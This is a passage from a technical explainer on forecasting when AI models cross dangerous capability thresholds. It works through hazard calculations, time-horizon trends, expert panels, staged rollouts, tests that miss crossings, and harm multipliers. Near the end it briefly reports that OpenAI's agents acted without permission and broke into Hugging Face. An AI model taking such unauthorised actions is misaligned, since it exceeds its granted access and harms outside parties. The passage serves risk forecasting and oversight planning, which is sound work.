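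*Discrete-time Competing-Risks Regression with or without Penalization* (Meir and Gorfine, 2023) sets out the calculation for hospital patients, whose stay in intensive care might end with discharge home, transfer or death. Each outcome has its own hazard, which is the chance that it happens in a period if the stay has not already ended. The chance of a particular outcome in a period is its hazard multiplied by the chance that the patient was still in intensive care when the period began.

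Suppose Company A forecasts whether and when one named model will cross the threshold, and keeps the quarterly hazards of 10%, 20%, 30% and 20%. In each quarter there is also a 10% chance that the company cancels the model before it crosses.

| Quarter of 2027 | Chance of neither event before it | Chance of crossing in it | Chance of cancellation in it | Cumulative probability of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
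| First | 100% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Second | 80% | 16% | 8% | 26% |
| Third | 56% | 16.8% | 5.6% | 42.8% |
| Fourth | 33.6% | 6.7% | 3.4% | 49.5% |

The chance of a crossing by the end of the year falls from 59.7% to 49.5%, although the crossing hazards are unchanged, and the median date no longer falls in 2027. There is a 27% chance that Company A cancels the model first, and a 23.5% chance that neither event happens by then. The company should report these two chances separately, because it no longer needs to prepare for the model's crossing if it has cancelled the model, but still does if neither event has happened.

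If the model can be cancelled, the hazard for a quarter is the chance of a first crossing in that quarter divided by the chance that neither crossing nor cancellation has happened before it, because a cancelled model can no longer cross. For the third quarter, this is 16.8% divided by 56%, or 30%. The earlier formula would divide by 1 − F(2), or 74%, and give 22.7%, which is too low.

The cumulative probability of crossing now has a limit below 100%. If the hazards stayed at 20% for crossing and 10% for cancellation after 2027, two-thirds of the remaining 23.5% would end in a crossing, and the total would level off at about 65%. *Bayesian survival analysis with BUGS* (2020) states that, in general, the cumulative curve for one of several competing events does not reach 100%.

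A forecaster who leaves out cancellation and reports 59.7% has calculated the chance in what *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* calls "an ideal world" where the other events do not exist. Satagopan and colleagues measured the difference this makes in two sets of patients. Among 755 people with Fanconi anaemia, a rare inherited disease, 120 developed a blood cancer and 199 died without developing one. The estimated chance of blood cancer by age 40 was 47.8% when the researchers treated those deaths as if the patients had left the study, and 31.8% when they counted death as a competing event.

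Among 305 women treated for breast cancer, 43 died of the disease and 25 of other causes. The same mistake raised the estimated 15-year chance of dying from breast cancer only from 17.6% to 18.6%. Similarly, the simpler calculation is good enough for a model that the company is very unlikely to cancel.

Company A may still want to know how likely the model would have been to cross if nobody had cancelled it, perhaps to judge whether cancelling was worthwhile. The 59.7% is the right figure only if a cancelled model would have been just as likely to cross as the ones the company keeps. This is doubtful, because a company might cancel a model when early tests suggest that it is close to the threshold, which would make 59.7% too low, or when it is disappointingly weak, which would make 59.7% too high. The company can't check this against past cases, because a cancelled model has no later test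 results. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who die of something other than the disease being studied, and *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* describes the assumption that the two events are independent as "untestable and unjustifiable".

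## Estimating the chance before release from trends, past rates and expert panels

The hazards of 10%, 20%, 30% and 20% for Company A in 2027 were only an example. A forecaster has to estimate such figures before the model exists, mostly from how fast earlier models improved, how often similar events have happened, and what experts expect. The dates estimated from these sources can be years apart for the same threshold, so the forecaster has to decide how much to trust each source.

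### From a trend to a date

Suppose the threshold is an 80% time horizon of eight hours on METR's software tasks. A model at that level succeeds four times out of five on tasks that take a skilled human eight hours. On 8 May 2026 METR put Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. To reach eight hours, the horizon had to grow by a factor of 8 ÷ 3.1, or 2.58, which is 1.37 doublings. The general formula is:

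months to crossing = log₂(threshold ÷ current horizon) × doubling time in months

If the doubling time is four months, the crossing comes after 5.5 months, in late October 2026. If the doubling time is three months, the crossing comes after 4.1 months, in mid-September 2026, and if it is seven months, after 9.6 months, in late February 2027.

The four-month figure comes from AISI, which calculates that METR's 80% horizon doubled every 4.2 months from late 2024, or every 4 months with Mythos included. Seven months is roughly the long-run pace, since horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, according to Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Three months would suit a forecaster who thinks progress is speeding up. METR plots horizons against release dates, and counting from Mythos Preview's release on 7 April makes every date a month earlier.

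Estimates of the doubling time can look more precise than they are. For its own cyber tasks, AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. Leaving out any single model keeps the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, but the November estimate was far outside that range. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. AISI warns that its fitted curve is not a prediction and that the evidence does not show when AI will reach a particular threshold. Forecasters therefore have good reason not to quote a single date, but they can still use the trend with a wide range of doubling times.

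*AI and Biological Risk*, a 2025 blog post from Forecasting AI Futures, used this method to forecast when models would reach an eight-hour horizon. It started from GPT-5's 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. Eight hours was about two doublings away. At four months per doubling, the post expected models to reach it around April 2026. The 80% horizon had historically been about a quarter of the 50% horizon, so the post added two more doublings and expected the 80% horizon to reach eight hours in December 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, two months before the April date, with a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. Whether it actually crossed eight hours is uncertain, because the 95% interval Cotra gives for it runs from 5.3 to 66 hours.

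The post was mainly about AI that helps experts develop new biological weapons. It assumed that a model which could do eight-hour tasks fairly reliably would have this ability, although it called such evaluations "at best very weak proxies" for biological risk. A forecast that borrows a trend from another field in this way should also include a range for the time horizon that corresponds to the threshold. If that horizon could be anywhere from 4 to 16 hours, the crossing could come up to one doubling time, or four months, earlier or later than forecast.

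### Errors in the horizon itself

METR treats the time humans take on each task as exactly known, although this figure sometimes comes from a few attempts or a guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous re-analysis (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allowed for this uncertainty. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the normal spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

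A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or almost five months at four months per doubling. Mythos was nearly at the threshold in May if its true horizon was 7.1 hours, but the crossing was still ten months away if it was 1.35 hours. The error matters less for a forecast of METR's own published figure. METR uses the same human times for the current horizon and the threshold, so much of the error cancels out.

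Doubling the time horizon may also be harder at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. By the one-quarter rule, GPT-5's 80% horizon was only about 34 minutes in August 2025. Much of the recent 80% trend may therefore come from the range where progress was easier, and a doubling every four months may be too fast a pace to assume between three hours and eight. Mythos doubled the previous best 80% horizon of 1.5 hours, which is evidence against such a slowdown, but it is only one model.

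### From dates to a cumulative curve

To turn these dates into probabilities, the forecaster gives each doubling time a weight. Suppose the weights are 25% for three months, 50% for four and 25% for seven. If nothing else were uncertain, the cumulative probability would jump from 0% to 25% in mid-September, to 75% in late October and to 100% in February.

Uncertainty about the starting horizon smooths out these jumps. Suppose the forecaster treats the number of doublings still needed as a bell curve centred on 1.37, and uses ErnestScribbler's 1.2 doublings as its standard deviation. Then the chance of a crossing within t months is

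F(t) = Σ w(d) × Φ((t/d − 1.37) / 1.2)

where d is a doubling time, w(d) is its weight, and Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. The fraction t/d is the number of doublings that fit into t months. The last column of the table adds a 15% chance that horizons stop growing altogether, which is a judgement and not a measurement.

| Date | Only the doubling time uncertain | Starting horizon also uncertain | With a 15% chance of a stall |
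|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May 2026 | 0% | 13% | 13% |
| 8 August 2026 | 0% | 30% | 27% |
| 8 November 2026 | 75% | 53% | 47% |
| 8 February 2027 | 75% | 73% | 64% |
| 8 May 2027 | 100% | 86% | 75% |
| 8 November 2027 | 100% | 96% | 83% |

The 13% on the first day is the chance that Mythos already had the ability and METR's estimate was too low. The formulas for period probabilities and hazards also apply to this curve. For example, the last column gives a 17% chance that the crossing falls between November and February. If it has not happened by 8 November, the hazard for those three months is 17 out of 53, or 32%.

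The curve describes the best model from any developer, so a company whose models usually trail the best by four months should move the whole curve four months later. The best horizon changes only when a new model appears, so a forecaster who knows the release schedule should also move some probability towards the expected release dates.

Epoch AI's index provides a second trend to check against the first. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models that do not reason step by step. The index also has measurement error. The 90% interval for GPT-5.6 Sol runs from 158.7 to 164.4, a range equal to about five months of progress at the current rate.

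### Newer measurements and faster progress

METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on reporting by The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, the trend from Mythos would reach eight hours in early October.

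If a working week means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, reaching it does not show whether a model has crossed the threshold, because the ratio between the 80% and 50% horizons varies. The one-quarter rule gives an 80% horizon of 10 hours, which is past the threshold. But in April the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours and Opus 4.6's 50% horizon was about 12, a ratio of at most one-eighth, which would give 5 hours and fall short. A forecaster should therefore use an 80% measurement from METR.

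The doubling time may also be getting shorter. METR spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Scores for Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations remain very unsure how to interpret it.

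Acceleration matters little when the threshold is close. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting at four months, 1.37 doublings take 5.3 months instead of 5.5, but five doublings take 16 months instead of 20. For distant thresholds, a forecaster may do better with a model of what drives progress. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes the AI Futures Project's model, which uses time horizons to set how much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) an automated coder would need. The forecast date then depends on how fast effective compute grows.

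### Real work is harder than the benchmark

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tasks a computer can mark as right or wrong, and that extrapolating from benchmark trends greatly overestimates what AI can do in real research. He adds that the gap is growing.

His argument draws on OpenAI's data on its own staff's work. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a human four to eight hours rose from 13% in March 2026 to 35% in October. On two-to-four-hour tasks, it rose from 23% to 46%. This is fast progress, but both October figures are well below 80%.

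The same kind of extrapolation works here if the forecaster uses odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds on the longer tasks rose from 0.15 to 0.54 in seven months, a factor of 3.6. An 80% success rate means odds of 4, which would take another 11 months at that pace, until September 2027. Two data points are a weak basis for a forecast, and OpenAI's mix of tasks may change, but this date is about a year later than the benchmark trend suggests for tasks of a similar length. The later date therefore deserves more weight if the threshold is defined by what a model can do in a real company. A threshold defined by METR's test needs no such correction.

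### Past rates

Some thresholds have no trend to extrapolate, either because nobody measures the ability or because every model so far has scored zero. In these cases, the forecaster can count how many opportunities there have been for a model to cross the threshold.

After n attempts without a success, the simplest estimate of the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 0/n, or zero, which would make any new technology impossible. Laplace's rule of succession avoids this by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which gives 1/(n + 2). Epoch AI applies it to artificial general intelligence. Counting each year from 1956 to 2021 as a failed attempt gives n = 65, and so a chance of 1 in 67, or 1.5%, for 2022. But the same rule would have given researchers in 1956 a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years.

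The "semi-informative priors" behind Davidson's 2021 forecast replace Laplace's 50% with an estimate from history. Davidson looked at how long it took to achieve other ambitious technologies and to resolve famous mathematical conjectures, and used these cases to choose p, the chance of success on the first attempt. A second number, v, sets how firmly the forecaster believes p. After n failures, the chance on the next attempt is

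1 / (1/p + n/v)

With p at 1% and v at 1, a hundred failures cut the chance from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200. With v at 10, they cut it only to 1 in 110. The chance falls because each failure is evidence that the problem is hard, even though the model assumes that the true chance per attempt never changes. For v = 1, which Davidson mostly used, the chance of at least one success in the next m attempts is

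m / (1/p + n + m − 1)

Setting p to one-half turns this back into Laplace's rule, and n = 0 and m = 10 give the 91%.

The formula also helps to check published figures. Epoch AI's summary gives Davidson's best guess for p as 4%. With 65 failures and 15 years to go, that would mean a 14% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2036, but the summary's central figure for calendar years is 4%. A 4% chance by 2036 would require a p of about 1 in 300, so the summary has probably misreported p.

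The estimate depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. When Davidson counted each 1% increase in total research effort as an attempt, his central figure for 2036 rose from 4% to 8%. When he instead counted each 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power used for training, it was 15%. He gave the three definitions equal weight, and his overall estimate in 2021 was 8%. That estimate is now too old to use as a current forecast.

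A developer must also choose whether to count years or models as attempts. Suppose Company A has released one model a year for six years, none of which crossed the threshold, and plans to release four next year. If each year is an attempt, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1 in 8, or 12.5%, for next year. If each model is an attempt, it gives 4 in 11, or 36%. Counting models makes more sense here because the company plans to release them more often than before.

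Neither answer accounts for how close the last model came to the threshold. Under this method, every model that falls short makes the next crossing look less likely, even when a rising horizon is bringing the threshold nearer with each release. Davidson lists the neglect of such evidence as a weakness of the method. A measured trend should therefore take precedence where one exists. Past rates are more useful for thresholds with no good test, and as a check on a forecaster who gives 60% for something that has never happened and cannot say what has changed.

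### What expert panels expect

Experts can allow for things a formula leaves out, such as a chip shortage or a change in the law. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) and members of the public. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them when a model would achieve 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more.

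The median expert gave a 50% chance that this would happen by 2030. The median superforecaster said 2028, and the median member of the public said 2037. When the survey opened, the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, which is 2.4 doublings short of eight hours. Even at seven months per doubling, the horizon would reach eight hours in September 2027.

These dates seem inconsistent with the panel's other answers. The median expert predicted a horizon of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, which implies a doubling about every seven months. Reaching eight hours from there takes only 1.2 more doublings. For that to happen during 2030, the doubling time would have to lengthen to between two and a half years and just over three. The superforecasters' answers imply a milder slowdown, to between 10 and 20 months per doubling. The two medians may come from different people, and some panelists may have had good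 reasons to expect a sharp slowdown. But people tend to answer questions about dates and quantities separately, and a forecaster who asks both can show panelists the conflict and let them revise.

Forecasts from conditional questions are easy to misread as overall forecasts. The panel's median date of 2050 for AGI assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert put the chance of that at 80%, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, which happens in about 2057 if we interpolate between the panel's figures for 2050 and 2065. The superforecasters' median of 2047 also translates to an overall chance of about 40%. In addition, most panelists might not agree that AGI exists until some time after it does.

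Company A could make the same mistake over a few months. Suppose its experts give a 60% chance of a crossing in the third quarter if the summer training run finishes on time, and 10% if it does not. If the run has a 70% chance of finishing on time, the overall chance is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%.

### The panels' record

Forecasters have mostly underestimated progress on recent benchmarks. Late in 2025, the panel's median expert predicted that the best score on the hardest problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. That score represents only 5 of 15 problems, and a note under the post says earlier models had collectively solved three already.

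Forecasters were underestimating AI progress before that survey. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). Forecasters also underestimated progress on the MATH, MMLU and QuaLITY benchmarks. Mythos's 3 hours 6 minutes was already close to the panel's median forecasts for the end of 2026, with more than seven months of the year left.

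Specialists who follow the trends closely have made the same error. In January 2026, Cotra forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. By March she thought her forecast was much too conservative, and the horizon of a working week that Faisal reports would be at the top of her range by November. Zvi, a blogger who expects very fast progress, writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that few people foresaw the acceleration at Anthropic either. He writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

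These misses are correlated, since many of them come from the same burst of progress. They also concern benchmarks, where AI does better than in OpenAI's day-to-day research. So the record supports moving a panel's date earlier when the threshold is a test score, but it is much weaker evidence about when a model will first cause real harm.

### Combining forecasters

Company A has to combine its panel's answers into one forecast, and the obvious way to combine them can be wrong. Suppose Ana gives the company a hazard of 50% in every quarter, Ben gives it 10%, and the company thinks each is equally likely to be right.

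| End of quarter | Ana's cumulative probability | Ben's cumulative probability | Average of the two curves | Curve from averaged hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Second | 75% | 19% | 47% | 51% |
| Third | 87.5% | 27.1% | 57.3% | 65.7% |
| Fourth | 93.8% | 34.4% | 64.1% | 76.0% |

Averaging the cumulative curves gives 64%, which is right if Ana and Ben each have an even chance of being correct. Averaging the hazards gives 30% a quarter and 76% for the year. This is too high because it keeps giving Ana and Ben equal weight after quarters without a crossing, even though such quarters are much more likely if Ben is right. The averaged curves imply quarterly hazards of 30%, 24%, 19% and 16%, which fall because each quarter without a crossing makes Ben more likely to be right. Davidson's yearly chance falls for the same reason.

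Company A can also average the panelists' probabilities for each period, since each is the difference between two points on a curve. It should not rely on the median panelist's curve alone, because that hides disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that uncertainty within each expert's own forecasts and disagreement between experts each account for about half of the total variation. A forecast that left out the disagreement would have a standard deviation about 30% too small. The same applies to the aggregate forecasts that the EU's code allows.

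The forecaster can combine a trend with a panel in the same way. In May 2026, the trend curve, allowing for a 15% chance of a stall, gave an 87% chance of an eight-hour horizon by the end of 2028, and the median superforecaster gave about 50%. Weighting the two equally gives 68%. Because panels have underestimated progress on benchmarks, a forecaster might reasonably give the trend twice the weight of the panel, which raises the figure to 75%. For a threshold defined by real work, a forecaster has good reason to give the panel at least as much weight as the trend.

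## Calculating the figures for a rollout in stages

Once Company A has finished training a model and found that it falls short of the threshold, the forecaster's question becomes whether this particular model will cross it as release widens from the company's own staff to selected testers and then to the public. The model can cross even if its weights stay the same, because its tools, computing budget and users all change during the release.

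### How a finished model can still cross

A harness, or scaffold, is the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions. *Self-Harness* (2026) tested three models on three benchmarks and changed only the harness, keeping the tools and computing budget fixed. Success rates rose in all nine combinations, including on tasks whose failures had not guided the changes. GLM-5 rose from 44.4% to 85.0% on AppWorld, a test of everyday tasks in simulated apps. It would have crossed an 80% threshold on that test without further training.

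Some teams also build much better harnesses than others. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) compares harnesses for Claude Opus 5, at the same reasoning setting, on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. The model got the maximum score of 100 on every public game with a system called Tycho, but averaged 39.95 on twenty of those games with the study's own harnesses. Tycho's developers used the whole public set when choosing their approach, so some of its lead may not carry over to new games. Even so, a tester with the weaker harness could badly underestimate what a more skilled user would get out of the same model.

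A larger computing budget can have a similar effect. Anterola and colleagues note that success rates on "The Last Ones", the simulated corporate network, rise with the logarithm of the token budget, with no sign of levelling off. A model that fails all ten attempts with 100 million tokens may therefore succeed with more.

Sometimes the model itself changes during a release. Customers with fine-tuning access can train it further on their own examples, and the company can replace it with a new version. Outsiders may not notice the replacement. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine companies that sell access to their models. DeepSeek had offered several successive versions under the name deepseek-chat since May 2024. None of the nine published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model it was serving was the one in its safety documents. The companies may have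 re-tested their updated models privately, but an outside forecaster cannot check.

Finally, users find better methods, such as a cleverer prompt or a better way to divide up a task, without the company changing anything.

The forecast's definition of a crossing must allow for these changes. Company A's definition for 2027 fixed the agent software and the token budget for the whole year, so a model with unchanged weights could never cross the threshold by gaining tools. In the staged forecast, the crossing happens when the tools, budget and methods available in a stage first enable the model to complete the simulated attack in at least 10 of 20 attempts, whether or not the company has noticed this ability.

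### The hazard of entering a stage and of staying in it

Some of these changes happen all at once when a stage begins, and others build up while it lasts. Gan makes a similar distinction for the risk of an AI catastrophe and credits it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. It depends on how much capability the developer adds and not on how quickly. State hazard comes from keeping a model in use at its current level of ability, and it builds up with every month. In Gan's model, the hazard per month is

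λ = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

where F is the level of capability, h is the state hazard at that level, k is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. If a developer slows down, it spends more months exposed to state hazard, but the total step hazard stays the same. If it pauses, step hazard stops and state hazard continues.

In Gan's work, the event is an irreversible loss of human control and the steps are gains in capability. Adapting this to stages of access means replacing the event with a threshold crossing and the steps with moves to a new stage, including any new tools, token limits, fine-tuning access or model version that come with it. State hazard becomes the monthly chance that the model crosses the threshold because users' methods improve.

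The factor e^(−S) has no counterpart in the adapted version. A companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), explains that slower development reduces the risk of catastrophe only if the extra safety knowledge outweighs the extra months of exposure. Safety research can make a dangerous ability less likely to cause harm, but it doesn't usually stop a model from having the ability. A longer stage therefore increases the chance of a crossing, with nothing to offset the increase.

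### A six-month rollout

Suppose Company A plans one month of internal use, two months with selected testers and three months of general release. For each stage, the forecaster estimates a hazard on entry and a hazard per month.

| Stage | Length | Hazard on entry | Hazard per month | Hazard for the whole stage | Period probability | Cumulative probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | 1 month | 2% | 1% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
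| Selected testers | 2 months | 4% | 2% | 7.8% | 7.6% | 10.5% |
| General release | 3 months | 5% | 3% | 13.3% | 11.9% | 22.4% |

The entry and each month combine in the same way as successive quarters:

stage hazard = 1 − (1 − entry hazard) × (1 − monthly hazard)^months

For the testers, this is 1 − 0.96 × 0.98², or 7.8%. The last two columns follow from the stage hazards as before.

The inputs are illustrative, but a forecaster could estimate real ones from past upgrades. If the model is 20 percentage points short of the threshold and 1 in 25 comparable changes of tools has added that much, the entry hazard from new tools is 4%. The forecaster could estimate the monthly hazard from how fast users have improved the scores of earlier models after release.

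The hazard is highest at the start of a stage. In general release it is 7.9% in the first month, which includes the entry into the stage, and then falls to 3%. Dividing the stage hazard equally among the three months would give 4.6% for each and underestimate the first. Company A should therefore concentrate its monitoring on the first few weeks of each stage.

A delay moves stage forecasts and calendar forecasts in opposite directions. Suppose the testers keep the model for two extra months. The chance of a crossing by the end of general release rises from 22.4% to 25.5%, because the model spends longer in use. But the chance of a crossing within six months of the start falls to 20.8%, because by then the model has had only one month of general release. A figure labelled only "by the end of the rollout" could refer to either the end of general release or the six-month date.

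### Would skipping the testers be safer?

Leaving out the tester stage would not necessarily lower Company A's total, even though each stage adds to the chance of a crossing. The public would immediately get everything that the testers would have received first. If the changes behind the 4% and 5% entry hazards both arrive on the day of general release, the combined entry hazard is 1 − 0.96 × 0.95, or 8.8%. The model would also spend five months in general release instead of three.

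After six months, the chance of a crossing is 24.0% without the tester stage and 22.4% with it. This small difference comes entirely from the lower monthly hazard during the two months with testers. Adding testers has a much larger effect on the stage at which the crossing happens. It lowers the chance that the model first crosses during general release from 21.0% to 11.9%.

The main benefit of staging a release is that any crossing of the threshold is more likely to happen while few people have access and the company can still halt the rollout. Staging does little to prevent a crossing.

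### How long the monthly hazard lasts

A constant monthly hazard is reasonable for a three-month stage but not for a long one. At 3% a month, three years in general release alone would give a 67% chance of a crossing. If the hazard never fell, any model would eventually cross any threshold as long as users kept trying.

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) give a reason to doubt this in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*. On their account, a model with frozen weights eventually reaches a ceiling, although rewriting its scaffold can bring large gains before then. The ceiling is one of their assumptions, and they have proposed but not run an experiment on the effect of scaffolds.

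If there is a ceiling, users should find fewer improvements as they approach it, so the monthly hazard should fall. If the hazard starts at 3% and halves every three months, the total chance of a crossing from time spent in general release levels off at about 17%. A forecaster who expects the company to keep the weights fixed should use a falling hazard for any stage that lasts longer than a few months. Each new version or round of fine-tuning can raise the ceiling, so the forecaster should treat each one as a new step with its own entry hazard.

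### When the next stage may not happen

The 22.4% figure applies only if Company A carries out its whole plan. Companies don't always do this. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested its protections, and it later held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

Suppose there is a 70% chance that general release follows if the tester stage is clean. The overall chance of a crossing is then 10.5% + 0.7 × 11.9%, or 18.9%. Multiplying the full 22.4% by 0.7 would give 15.7%, which is too low because the release decision affects only the last stage. If the company also might not move from internal use to testers, the forecaster multiplies the tester stage's period probability by the chance of that move, and the general stage's by the chance of both moves.

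The 18.9% is also correct only if the company withdraws the model when it decides against general release, so that the model cannot cross the threshold. If the company instead leaves the model with the testers for those three months, the 2% monthly hazard continues and the overall chance is 20.5%. Forecasters should state what happens to the model if there is no general release.

The company's decision to go ahead may depend on how close the model is to the threshold. Suppose 13.3% is the average hazard of general release across all the cases in which the tester stage is clean. If the company tends to hold back the more worrying models, the 30% of cases in which it stops might have a hazard of 20%. The other 70% would then have a hazard of 10.4%, and the overall figure would be 17.1% rather than 18.9%. The forecaster can avoid this problem by asking experts for the chance of a crossing in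 general release *given that the company has seen the testers' results and decided to go ahead*.

Both figures are useful. The 22.4% is the chance if the plan is followed, and the 18.9% also allows for the chance that it isn't. A committee deciding whether to approve the rollout needs the 22.4%. If it used the 18.9% to justify approval, the plan would look safer only because the committee might later refuse to continue it. Gan takes the same approach to rules for slowing AI development, asking what a rule can achieve if labs follow it, not whether they will.

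A government agency preparing for a crossing has no say in whether the rollout continues, so it needs the figure that includes the chance of a halt. The same seems true of the timeline estimates in the EU's Code of Practice, which give the date by which a company reasonably foresees *having* a model in a higher tier. Measure 4.2 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* allows a signatory to proceed only if it judges the model's risks acceptable. A signatory that reported only the figure that leaves out the chance of a halt would be assuming it will always pass its own check.

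Company A should give both figures along with the 70%, so that readers who disagree about the decision can substitute their own estimate.

### Crossings that the tests miss

A stage is clean if nobody observed a crossing, but tests can miss one. Suppose Company A's tests have an 80% chance of catching, by the end of the tester stage, any crossing that has happened so far. Out of 10,000 possible versions of the rollout, the model has crossed by then in 1,055. The tests catch 844 of these and miss 211. The model has not crossed in the other 8,945, so if the company finishes the tester stage without an alarm, the chance that the model has already crossed is 211 out of 9,156, or 2.3%.

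In general, if F is the cumulative probability of a crossing and d is the chance of detecting one, then

chance of a hidden crossing after no alarm = (1 − d) × F / (1 − d × F)

With a detection rate of only 50%, the chance of a hidden crossing is 5.6%.

Testing at the end of both stages helps only if the second test can detect crossings that the first missed. If each test independently has an 80% chance of detecting a crossing, one that happens during internal use has two chances of being detected, and the hidden probability falls to 1.8%. But if both tests use the same weak harness, a crossing that the first misses will probably escape the second too, and the hidden probability stays close to 2.3%. The second test is more useful if a different team runs it with different tools.

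The chance that the model has already crossed the threshold undetected carries over into the next stage. If Company A goes ahead with general release after no alarm, the chance that the model has crossed by the end of that stage is 2.3% + 97.7% × 13.3%, or 15.3%. Someone who took the lack of alarms as proof that the model had not crossed before general release would report 13.3%.

If the tests also raise a false alarm in 5% of cases where the model has not crossed the threshold, the chance of a hidden crossing after no alarm rises only to 2.4%. But about a third of the alarms would then be false, so the company would need a second, more thorough test before recording a crossing.

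The detection rate is hard to estimate because a missed crossing leaves no record unless somebody finds it later. One source of evidence is how often a company's earlier tests missed abilities that later tests found in the same model. Measure 4.1 of the Code similarly requires signatories, when judging whether a risk is acceptable, to include a safety margin that accounts for how far their tests may fall short of drawing out the model's abilities and how accurate similar assessments have been.

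### Access and expected harm

The chance of a crossing is only part of what a company needs to know when it plans its stages, because a crossing during internal use gives far fewer attackers a chance to exploit the model than one during general release. Anterola and colleagues account for this with a multiplier:

expected harm under a release condition = multiplier × expected harm with public access

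The multiplier combines how many attackers get access, how much of the ability they can still use, how many attempts they can make and how often they escape detection, plus an allowance for leaks. The values for cyberattacks depend on the attacker.

| Release condition | Multiplier for the least skilled attackers | Multiplier for state-level attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Weights free to download | 2.00 | 2.00 |
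| Public access | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Trusted users only | 0.001 | 0.090 |
| Internal use only | about 0 | about 0 |

Restricting access to trusted users excludes amateurs much better than it excludes state-level attackers, because a government can pose as a legitimate customer. Anterola and colleagues call the values they use here "uncited author priors", chosen to illustrate the method, and say that nobody should use them in release decisions without independent checks.

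The multiplier applies to harm, not to the chance of crossing. A forecaster who multiplied the tester stage's 7.8% hazard by 0.009, the value for organised criminals who break into company networks, would get 0.07%. That would be far too low, because the model is no less likely to gain the ability when few people can use it.

The chance that the model has crossed the threshold should be multiplied by the harm it would then do. Anterola and colleagues estimate that a model as capable as Mythos Preview, which in a later test completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, would add about $68 billion a year to global cyber harm if anyone could use it. But they attribute about $50 billion of this to things that weaker models can already do, such as helping with phishing, so the crossing itself adds about $18 billion. Restricting access to trusted users reduces this to about $160 million.

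At the end of Company A's tester stage, the model has a 10.5% chance of having crossed the threshold, so the expected added harm is about $17 million a year. At the end of general release without safety filters, the chance is 22.4% and the expected added harm is about $4 billion a year. The chance of a crossing roughly doubles between these two points, but the expected harm rises more than 200-fold. Better estimates could change this ratio greatly. The dollar figures also depend on an estimate of worldwide cybercrime costs that ranges from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and they leave out any help that AI gives to defenders.

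The value of about zero for internal use is the least convincing. It accounts for people misusing a model, including insiders and thieves, but not for a model acting without permission, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI treats unauthorised actions by a model as a risk during both internal development and external release. The multiplier omits this risk, so a company needs to estimate it separately.

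### When to test again

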